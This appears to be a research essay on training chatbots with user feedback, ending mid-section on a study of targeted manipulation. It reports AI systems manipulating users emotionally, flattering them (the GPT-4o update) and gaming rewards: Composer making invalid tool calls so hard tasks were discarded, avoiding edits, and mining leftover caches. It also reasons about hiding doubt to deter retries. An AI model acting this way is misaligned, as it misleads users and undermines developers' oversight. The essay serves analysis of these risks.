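People say goodbye to chatbots often enough for the chatbots' answers to matter. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. They then tested six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support from an artificial character. In each app they ran 200 short chats, ended each with a farewell such as "I think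 I'll log off now", and recorded the app's answer. The apps' answers were real, but the 1,200 "real farewells" mentioned in the abstract came from a fixed list, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats.

Across five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of the answers used an emotional tactic to delay the user. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the character would suffer and hinting at something the user would miss. About one in eight manipulative answers also described physical restraint, such as a character grabbing the user's arm.

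The researchers tested whether such messages work by having 1,161 people each talk to a GPT-4 companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages modeled on the apps. After the polite goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages, so at least 77% sent none, and in those conversations the reply would have had a continuation label of 0. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people sent an average of 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the polite goodbye. All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the polite one did.

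The researchers also read 250 conversations in which a user had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave. Some were curt ("You can't stop me"), while many were careful not to hurt the character's feelings. A label that records only whether the user replied would count all these replies in the chatbot's favor.

Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained much of the extra engagement. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" message were more curious than those who got a polite goodbye, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing the chat. The effect was as strong after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

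A weakness of both experiments is that the researchers decided when participants had to say goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave. Someone who is late for work would probably be harder to keep in the conversation.

Rewarding replies for bringing users back, a remedy that Chai's retention results might suggest, may discourage only some forms of manipulation. This depends on people abandoning an app that manipulates them. In a fourth study, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The rating was 74 out of 100 when the character refused to let the user go, 46 when it said a neutral goodbye, and 43 when it sent the "one more thing" message. If real users behave the same way, training on retention would discourage clinging and threats but do little about suspense, the tactic that kept people longest.

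None of this shows that training on user reactions caused the apps' behaviour. De Freitas and colleagues say that it could come from optimizing the model, from developers' instructions or from side effects of further training, and they leave the question open. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, whose writers may have wanted them to be clingy. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which people beg each other to stay, and they could have learned the behaviour from it.

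The differences between the apps also don't show whether training for longer conversations produces these tactics. Chai is the only company in the group known to have selected replies for longer conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. The label may matter less than the character's design. Chai may also have changed its system since 2023, or its combined label, which also penalized retries, may have discouraged the more irritating tactics. A convincing test would train one model with and without a continuation label and count the manipulative answers each version gives to the same 200 goodbyes.

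### Questions at the end of an answer

De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and their results do not carry over easily to them. People use companion apps for a relationship, whereas most people who ask an assistant for help with a task such as a spreadsheet don't feel obliged to say goodbye. An assistant is more likely to keep the conversation going by adding a question or offer after a finished answer.

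Such questions are harder to judge than guilt trips because many are useful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes several in its examples of good behavior. In one, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old emails. The recommended reply proposes archiving the emails instead and asks, "Sound good, or do you want me to handle anything differently?" Without the question, the assistant might delete something the user needs. If the assistant had already finished the job and asked whether the user wanted tips on managing email, the question would mostly serve to keep the chat going. Either question gets a continuation label of 1 when the user answers.

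Pang and colleagues' figures for replies that ask for information are limited evidence here, because they cover questions anywhere in a reply, including good ones, and because BlenderBot was built for casual conversation, where asking questions is normal. Studies of today's assistants also need a baseline like the paper's most probable draft, since an increase in closing questions after an update could come from user reactions, from a change in the model's instructions, or from a change in what annotators prefer. Developers could isolate the effect of the continuation signal by updating two copies of the same model on the same data, removing the signal from one.

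### What OpenAI has promised

Chai set out to hold its users' attention and published the results, while OpenAI has publicly taken the opposite position. OpenAI's October 2025 specification has a "No other objectives" section that users and app developers can't override. It forbids the assistant to pursue goals that don't follow from its instructions, and names revenue, upselling and self-preservation among them. In one example, a user with little money wonders about paying for a subscription, and the approved reply says the free plan may be enough. The list of forbidden goals does not mention engagement or time spent, although OpenAI presents it as incomplete.

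Five months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described the same section as a commitment to optimize responses "for user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". The October text contains no such statement about time, so OpenAI presumably revised the section in between. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* also describes OpenAI as tuning ChatGPT to give answers and support without drawing people into endless chats.

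The promise depends on the word "non-beneficial". The qualification is sensible, because an hour spent learning to program is not a problem to be fixed. But a continuation signal can't show which time was beneficial, so someone has to decide. OpenAI also describes the specification as "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the details of training. Readers therefore learn what the company intends, but not whether it uses continued conversation as a signal when it trains ChatGPT. By contrast, Nie and colleagues said how far they relied on such signals in training Meta's AI characters.

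A model could also follow a rule about objectives and still end every answer with a question. It does not need the goal of keeping people talking if training has reinforced replies that end that way. OpenAI accepts that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the specification, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. It has also published test scenarios meant to cover as many of the specification's requirements as possible.

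The rule is weaker still for companion apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models. It forbids goals that don't follow from the assistant's instructions, but an app developer can instruct the assistant to keep users talking. The remaining limit is a separate principle that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The October document doesn't specify whether this principle covers a character that says "before you go" to a million people.

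## Prompting thanks and approval

Users may give thanks or a thumbs up to a reply that pleases them without helping them. These still seem safer as labels than a continued chat, because an annoyed user rarely gives either. In Pang and colleagues' test, for example, the joy label led to less controversial replies.

In the spreadsheet example, the assistant could make thanks more likely in several ways that don't improve the answer. It could say that the sheet now works perfectly, which the user will probably believe until they check further down. It could praise the question. If the user already suspects B4, it could agree, whether or not B4 is at fault. It could also leave out the second error in the cell below, since news of another problem would spoil the user's relief at solving the first.

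Asking "Did that fix it?" gets more users to respond. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users are satisfied. If the reply doesn't ask, eight of them say thanks, four of the dissatisfied users complain, and everyone else leaves. If it does ask, 40 say thanks and ten complain. The average of a label that gives 1 for thanks and 0 for anything else, including silence, rises from 0.08 to 0.40, although the answer is the same. Counting only the users who write back doesn't remove the effect, because the share who say thanks still rises from 67% to 80%. The question also helps the developer, who now hears about ten failures instead of four, but the label rewards only the additional thanks.

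### Early chatbots trained on users' moods

Researchers were training chatbots to improve people's moods years before ChatGPT. Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, wanted more empathetic replies, and reasoned that an empathetic reply should make the other person feel better. They trained a predictor that reads the conversation and a candidate reply, then estimates how positive the user's next message will be. That estimate is the reward R, and training minimizes:

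L = λ × [ −(1/T) Σₜ (R − R̂ₜ) log P(wₜ) ] + (1 − λ) × L_text

Here T is the length of the reply, P(wₜ) is the probability the chatbot gave to its t-th word, and R̂ₜ is the baseline for that word, as in other policy-gradient methods. L_text is the usual penalty for departing from human-written replies, which keeps the output readable. λ sets the balance between this penalty and the policy-gradient term.

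The predictor was right about 71% of the time. Crowdworkers rated replies from 50 dialogues for empathy on a scale of 1 to 5, and gave the trained chatbot 3.33, the same chatbot without the reward 3.01, and human-written replies 3.65. In one dialogue, a person says they froze when their turn came on a rollercoaster. The chatbot without the reward says that sounds fun, while the trained one gives a better reply, "I bet you were scared". But the crowdworkers judged the replies as outsiders, and nobody responded to the replies. The experiment therefore didn't measure whether users felt better, and it didn't check whether the chatbot was steering them.

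Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, went further and let people talk to the trained chatbots. Their reward (with rounded weights) was:

reward = 0.157 × question + 0.153 × laughter + 0.148 × words elicited + 0.142 × sentiment + 0.142 × sentiment transition + 0.138 × similarity + 0.120 × conversation length

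Laughter is the number of times the user types "ha". Sentiment comes from a model that predicts which emoji would suit the user's message, and sentiment transition measures whether the user's happiest moment came after their unhappiest. Similarity compares the meaning of the chatbot's reply with that of the user's message. The question term adds 0.5 if the reply contains a question word and 0.5 if it contains a question mark, so the chatbot can get these points whatever the user does.

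The researchers trained on 14,232 logged exchanges, then had 90 crowdworkers chat with the results. A chatbot trained with no limit on how far it could drift from normal language learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every reply to the maximum length, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" A second chatbot, penalized for moving away from the original language model, wrote plausible English but became more polite, cheerful and supportive. It told one user that it was "so happy that you're not alone", and the user thanked it. The researchers noticed the shift only after training and measured it with lists of phrases, including "you're right" and "that's a good idea". A chatbot trained on laughter alone became the most supportive and cheerful.

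Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, repeated the work with about 45,000 exchanges and 80 new crowdworkers. The table compares the original chatbot with two versions of the penalized method, which differ in how they estimate future reward. The last two columns are standardized scores, where 0 is average.

| Chatbot | Quality (out of 7) | Sum of five ratings | Up and down votes | Positive reactions in users' messages |
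|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.65 | 16.03 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Trained, version Q | 2.23 | 12.18 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Trained, version Ψ | 1.98 | 11.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The chatbot that drew the warmest messages got the worst ratings. The fall in quality for version Q could be chance, but the falls in the sum of the five ratings are too large to be chance. Jaques and colleagues attribute the low ratings to repetition, since the trained chatbots kept returning to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. Users may have sent warm messages out of politeness to a kind but boring chatbot. Comparing users' messages with their later ratings was useful because it showed that the reward did not match users' own judgment. This check couldn't reveal steering that also raised the ratings, and the researchers did not ask whether the chatbots had changed anyone's beliefs.

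### Two newer ways to reward approval

A conversational recommender is a chatbot that suggests films or other items. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback*, trained a small one with a reward model built from three scores:

- engagement = time spent on the response
- sentiment shift = the user's sentiment after the recommendation − their sentiment before it
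- relevance = cos(query, item), which is higher when the request and the suggested item are closer in meaning

Both the users and the time they spent were simulated. On a set of conversations about films, the right item was among the top five suggestions in 56.0% of cases, up from 42.3%. A version rewarded only for sentiment shift reached 46.9%, so rewarding mood did improve the suggestions in this simulation. Yang and colleagues also report a 17.1% gain in satisfaction, but this means much less because they calculated satisfaction from engagement and sentiment, two of the things they rewarded. They found that the trained model used more positive language, but didn't test whether the language or the films had improved the users' moods. They leave the risk of reward hacking to future work.

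Rewarding recommendations for improving a user's mood could in principle teach a model trained over whole conversations to lower the mood first. Suppose the user's sentiment falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 during discouraging small talk, then returns to 0.6 after a recommendation. The recommendation earns +0.2, and if only recommendations count, the model isn't penalized for the earlier fall.

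The other newer method does without a numerical score. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, collect replies along with written feedback on each one, and train the model to reproduce a reply when given the question and the feedback it received. They then place glowing feedback, such as "Accurate and clear", before a new question, and the model writes the kind of reply that tends to get such feedback. In the ideal case:

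π(r | x, c⁺) ∝ π₀(r | x) × p(c⁺ | x, r)

Here x is the question, r is the reply, c⁺ is the positive feedback, and π₀ is the original model. Luo and colleagues show that this is the best solution when the reward is log p(c⁺ | x, r), with a penalty for moving away from π₀. The model is thus rewarded for how likely its reply is to be praised, even though no one has assigned a score.

If the earlier replies A and B have chances of praise equal to their expected labels, 0.62 and 0.74, and the original model writes them equally often, the new model writes B 54% of the time. Luo and colleagues then repeatedly generate replies under positive feedback, collect fresh feedback and train again. If every round worked ideally, B's share would reach 71% after five, although B is wrong just as often as A.

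They tested the method on mathematics and reasoning problems, with feedback written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0% to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from a standard method that used numerical scores. On one of these tests, accuracy was 68.5% when they asked the model for a reply that would draw praise and 17.1% when they asked for one that would draw harsh criticism. The model had clearly learned which kinds of answers tend to receive each kind of feedback.

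No people took part in the experiment, so the assistant had no users to steer. Luo and colleagues assume only that feedback is "non-deceptive", and a user who sincerely thanks the assistant for reply B meets that condition. Their experiment also gives a small reason for caution. When the requested praise mentioned conciseness, short replies earned that praise and training kept making replies shorter, so the researchers had to remove comments about length from the feedback they asked for.

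### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user approval causing problems in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, a week after the update.

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. Reinforcement learning uses several rewards, for answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including an additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users.

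Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, that this probably amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward and retrained the model.

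Changes to a reward system that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.6 on every reward, while a flattering one scores 0.5 on the primary reward and 0.8 on each of two new ones. With a weight of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on one new reward, the flattering reply scores 0.56, below the frank reply's 0.6. If both new rewards are added at 0.2 each, the primary reward's weight falls to 0.6 and the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.62. Testing each new reward separately would miss this problem.

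Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their behavior with that of everyone else. Thumbs ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns suggested that users liked the new model. This was weak reassurance, because if thumbs ratings reward flattery during training, they will also favor it in the test.

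Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users. It now says this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the new GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

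OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the change to be minor.

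None of these commitments removes user feedback from training. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lists thumbs ratings among the signals the company normally uses to teach its models, so the April change probably added a reward based on those ratings rather than using them for the first time. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes its plan to revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help much more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery that keeps them satisfied.

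OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, and the company has worked with mental-health professionals on new tests. The reported drop doesn't show whether OpenAI still uses thumbs ratings in the reward, because a strong enough competing reward could keep sycophancy low even if it does.

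### Did users like agreement, or did it change their minds?

User feedback could favor a sycophantic model for two reasons. Suppose someone shows the assistant an angry resignation letter, and it calls the letter brave and well judged. The user may click thumbs up because the support is pleasant, while still doubting that sending the letter is wise. Or the reply may convince them that sending it is wise, and they click because the advice seems correct. Only the second click depends on a belief that the reply produced. OpenAI's records would contain the same click in both cases, and its account includes no data on what users believed.

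There is some evidence that people simply prefer agreement, but less than the theory's popularity suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons between replies, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing was appropriate. Training on such data would teach a model to agree somewhat too much on some topics, but not to flatter users everywhere.

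People showed a clearer preference when they talked to the assistants themselves. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that they simply liked it rather than being persuaded by it, since persuaded people would probably have praised the advice too. But an assistant can make people feel understood without understanding them, and their choice alone doesn't show whether that happened.

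*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that flattering replies change people's beliefs. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. People who got the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than those who didn't, by about two points out of seven in the imagined disputes and one point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends, by 28% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality in both experiments, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use the AI again.

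The same replies changed people's minds and earned better ratings. The second explanation predicts this, but the result doesn't prove it, because a reply could have the two effects independently. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the people whose beliefs moved most also gave the highest ratings. In the live experiment, the researchers had also instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the gap in ratings may therefore come from people disliking condemnation, and a balanced reply might have narrowed it.

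Participants were about equally likely to describe either AI with words like "objective" and "fair". Many of them therefore probably didn't notice that the sycophantic one was siding with them regardless of the facts, just as many users of reply B don't notice its errors. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made any difference. But telling people that a reply came from an AI doesn't tell them that the AI would have agreed with almost anything.

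The reaction to GPT-4o suggests that this second kind of knowledge matters. Users in OpenAI's test approved of the model, but within days of its launch people were posting its excessive praise online as a joke or a warning. They may have tired of the flattery or come to see that it had little to do with what they had written. Others remained fond of GPT-4o. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) reports that one user cried at the news of the plan to scrap it.

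To help separate the explanations, researchers could ask people to rate a reply, tell them that the AI had been instructed to agree, show them the strongest case against their own view, and ask them to rate the reply again. A sharp drop in ratings would mean that much of the first approval had rested on a false impression, while little change would mean that people simply liked the agreement. Cheng and colleagues told participants in the live experiment which kind of AI they had talked to, but only after collecting the ratings.

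## Avoiding regenerations, complaints and other negative labels

A model can raise its average label by preventing bad reactions as well as by prompting good ones. If thanks scores 1, silence 0 and a complaint −1, turning ten complaints into silence adds as much to the total as turning ten silences into thanks. Better answers prevent complaints, but a model can also avoid a negative label if the exchange never reaches the training data, if the model doesn't take the action that the reward scores, or if its reply makes the user less likely to object.

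Cursor reports that Composer learned to get its responses excluded from the data and to avoid the action being scored. There is less evidence that assistants learn to discourage users from objecting.

### Exchanges that never reach the training data

Composer works by calling tools, such as one that reads a file or one that runs a command. If a call names a tool that doesn't exist or leaves out required information, it is invalid and nothing runs. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

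Suppose that an example earns 1 if the user is satisfied, −1 if not, and 0 if it is discarded. On an easy task, where Composer succeeds 90% of the time, trying earns 0.8 on average. On a hard task, where it succeeds 30% of the time, trying earns −0.4, so Composer does better by making a broken call, which gets the example discarded. Suppose also that training works as it did for replies A and B, but with exp(average reward) as the multiplier. If Composer starts out making broken calls on 1% of hard tasks, it will make them on 7% after five rounds, 36% after ten and 80% after fifteen, while broken calls on easy tasks will almost disappear.

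No training example in this calculation rewards a broken call. Training makes attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, responses that are neither rewarded nor penalized, such as broken calls, become more likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer emitted the broken calls "deliberately", but the pattern can arise without a plan if the model sometimes makes broken calls and can roughly tell hard tasks from easy ones.

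Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would now receive −1, which is less than the average reward for any attempt with some chance of success. Software can detect an invalid call without relying on the user's reaction, so a persuasive reply can't prevent the penalty.

Other kinds of data cleaning carry a similar risk. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, discusses masking, where developers exclude attempts that run past the maximum length. It cites one study where masking made outputs grow too quickly and another where it improved accuracy and clarity on short and medium-length reasoning tasks. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small tests and kept the overlong attempts in its data.

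### Avoiding the action that the reward scores

Sometimes doing nothing should cost the model nothing. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrates the reward for Tab, Cursor's code-completion model, with a simple scheme. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

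0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when p is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. A reward of zero for showing nothing makes sense here because the programmer hasn't asked for anything.

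A model can also avoid rejection by suggesting only easy things. GitHub originally tuned its Copilot completions for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. Almost any programmer will accept a closing bracket, but it saves them little typing. GitHub now also optimizes for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

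Unlike Tab's users, Composer's users have asked for work. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But because of a quirk in the reward function, Jackson and colleagues write, "the incentive never reverses". Editing rates fell, and would have kept falling steeply without a correction.

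They don't publish the reward function, but a simple one could have this property. Suppose an edit earns 0 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 95% chance of surviving then has an expected reward of −0.05, so asking is the better choice unless the edit is certain to survive. Tab's reward, by contrast, favors acting once the chance of success is above 25%. If each question earned −0.1 instead of 0, editing would be the better choice whenever the chance of survival was above 90%.

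That penalty is hard to set, because a question can save a user hours of work or ask for something they have already explained. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilize it, but the post doesn't describe the modification. Too high a penalty for questions would bring back overeager editing. *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists a test for overeager editing, in which the model gets questions it should answer without changing any code. It also lists a test of how the model handles ambiguous requests, but none of whether it asks needless questions about clear ones.

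### The reported gains

In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, users kept edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Latency, the delay before a response, also fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say whether the tests came before or after the two fixes.

The timing matters because avoiding risky edits would by itself raise the persistence figure. Suppose Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 95%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half. Users then keep 86% of all the edits. If Composer replaces half of the risky edits with questions, the figure rises to 90%, although none of the edits is better. That is a larger rise than Cursor reported. The table of gains doesn't include the editing rate, which would help to rule out this explanation. Part of the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups could also come from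 faster responses.

All of this is Cursor's own account. A company has little reason to invent embarrassing failures, so the two learned behaviours are easy to believe, though Cursor doesn't report how common the broken calls became. The fixes and the gains deserve more caution, because Cursor sells the product and has published no data that would let others check them.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

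Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on live reactions, but argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with". In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users are trying to get work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. The researchers also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

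The argument depends on that last condition, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture something users want. Both of Composer's tricks exploited such failures. Users could presumably see that a task had stalled, or that Composer had asked a question when they wanted code. But Cursor had thrown out the examples with broken calls, so any complaints about them never affected the reward, and annoyance at needless questions evidently affected it too little to stop them. Users can correct a model only if they see the failure and object to it, and the objection affects the reward.

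Cursor also credits monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the fall in editing. Monitoring works in simulations too, where there are no users to complain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover Python type-checking cache and used it to work out a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with automated monitoring tools.

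Users are a good check on failures that are obvious and appear quickly. Cursor uses a language model to read users' responses to the agent's work, and treats a pasted stack trace, the error listing that a crashed program prints, as a reliable sign of failure. Code that crashes immediately will often produce a stack trace, but code with a security hole, or a rounding error that affects one invoice in a thousand, usually won't. Composer typically receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that shows up a month later comes too late to be included. Cursor also tracks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals, which covers a longer period, but code can stay in a codebase for years because nobody has read it.

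Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This should improve feedback on outcomes that are easy to test, but may worsen it where users have to read the code to find the fault, since there will be more code to read.

### What Cursor changed afterwards

Cursor has since used the same kind of signal to train Cursor Router, which launched in July 2026 and picks a model for each request from several companies' offerings. The training used more than 600,000 live requests, with user satisfaction as the reward. *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* (O'Keefe and Volkov) describes a user moving on to the next task as a strong positive signal and a user correcting the agent as a strong negative one. An error that the user doesn't notice can therefore count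 as a success, and a model whose errors are hard to notice could be picked for more requests, even if no one changes its weights.

The router's Compass component predicts whether the user will be satisfied, and the router sends turns that look difficult to stronger models. Turns that Compass rated most likely to succeed got a positive signal 96% of the time, against 71% for those it rated least likely. Compass therefore predicts reactions well, but the figures don't measure how much of the work that got a positive signal in the lower group was correct, and users probably find errors hardest to spot in the most complex work.

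Cursor's accounts of training Composer itself also describe feedback that doesn't depend on users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with added rewards for coding style and communication and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The team also watched for new habits during training, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and sometimes added rewards to counter them.

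For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a form of self-distillation that uses a short reminder in place of the user's next message. For example, when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the reminder lists the available tools. A single bad call among hundreds barely changes the score for a whole session, so correcting it directly is more efficient. The reminder is also safer feedback than a user's complaint, because sounding confident doesn't change whether the tool exists. Cursor doesn't mention live reactions in its account of this model, so it's unclear whether it still trains Composer on them.

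### Making users less likely to object

People usually press regenerate because they think a reply is poor and expect another attempt to be better. A reply can weaken either belief without being a better answer. In the spreadsheet example, suppose the assistant suspects B4 but isn't sure. Some users will regenerate if it admits this, and fewer will if it hides its doubt.

Suppose the diagnosis is right 70% of the time with either reply, but 30% of users retry after the candid reply and only 12% after the confident one. The average regeneration label would be 0.70 for the candid reply and 0.88 for the confident one. Training would then teach the assistant to stop admitting doubt, including when the diagnosis is wrong and the user most needs the warning. Telling the user that any other method would give the same result could also reduce retries.

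A question can also move the conversation away from the problem. If the assistant ends its diagnosis with "Shall I format the column too?", the user's next message is likely to be about formatting. A system that treats moving on as success might then label the diagnosis as good before the user has checked it.

These effects are larger if the developer trains only on exchanges where the user reacted explicitly. Suppose 40 users say thanks and ten complain, so 80% of the labels are positive. Now suppose a more confident tone convinces five of the ten that the mistake was theirs, and they leave without writing anything. Their exchanges drop out of the data, as Composer's broken calls did, and the share of positive labels rises to 89%.

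No published experiment appears to isolate replies that discourage regeneration, so the idea that training encourages them is still an inference from the incentive. Irvine and colleagues came close with their regeneration label, but they didn't examine whether the chosen replies were better or just harder to question. The gain in retention suggests they were better. But the users were chatting with fictional characters, who have few factual errors to hide, so the result is weak evidence about assistants that diagnose problems in spreadsheets.

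Pang and colleagues found a hint that selecting replies by user reactions can make an assistant change the subject more often. When they chose BlenderBot's replies using a label that combined the sentiment and length of the user's next message, the replies asked for off-topic information much more often. They suggest that slightly irrelevant questions may keep the user engaged. However, this was a different label, and no users saw the new replies. In Williams and colleagues' simulated booking test, the assistant sometimes questioned whether the user should make the trip, which could prevent a complaint about the failed booking.

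In a direct test, researchers would give one group of users an answer that admits doubt and another group the same answer without the admission, then compare how often each group retries when the answer is wrong. They could then repeat the two-copy comparison suggested for closing questions, this time removing the regeneration label, and count how often each copy admits doubt on questions that both get wrong equally often.

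The results would still need careful reading, because not every repeated request is an objection. Jin and colleagues treat a request that a user repeats without comment as a sign of dissatisfaction. In one example, a person planning a children's summer camp asks for 20 ideas for themes, then for 20 more creative ones, then for 20 more. That person may have liked the second list and wanted a longer one. A model could avoid this negative label by offering 40 ideas at the start, which might be what the person wanted.

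## Learning which users can be steered

In the examples so far, the assistant has treated every user alike. Real assistants often have information about the user, from the way the user writes and, in many products, from a stored memory of earlier conversations. If a few users reward steering and most don't, an assistant gets the highest average label by steering those few and behaving well with everyone else.

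A gameable user is someone an assistant can lead, by harmful means, into giving positive feedback. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback teaches a model to find gameable users. This is the preprint of the paper whose simulated bookings were mentioned earlier, and it remains the most direct experiment on the question.

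### The training loop

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for conversations, and no training run used the same one twice.

In each round the assistant held thousands of simulated conversations. A second model played the user and rated every reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view. The reward for a reply was the average rating, weighted by how probable the second model considered each number:

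reward = Σₖ k × P(k)

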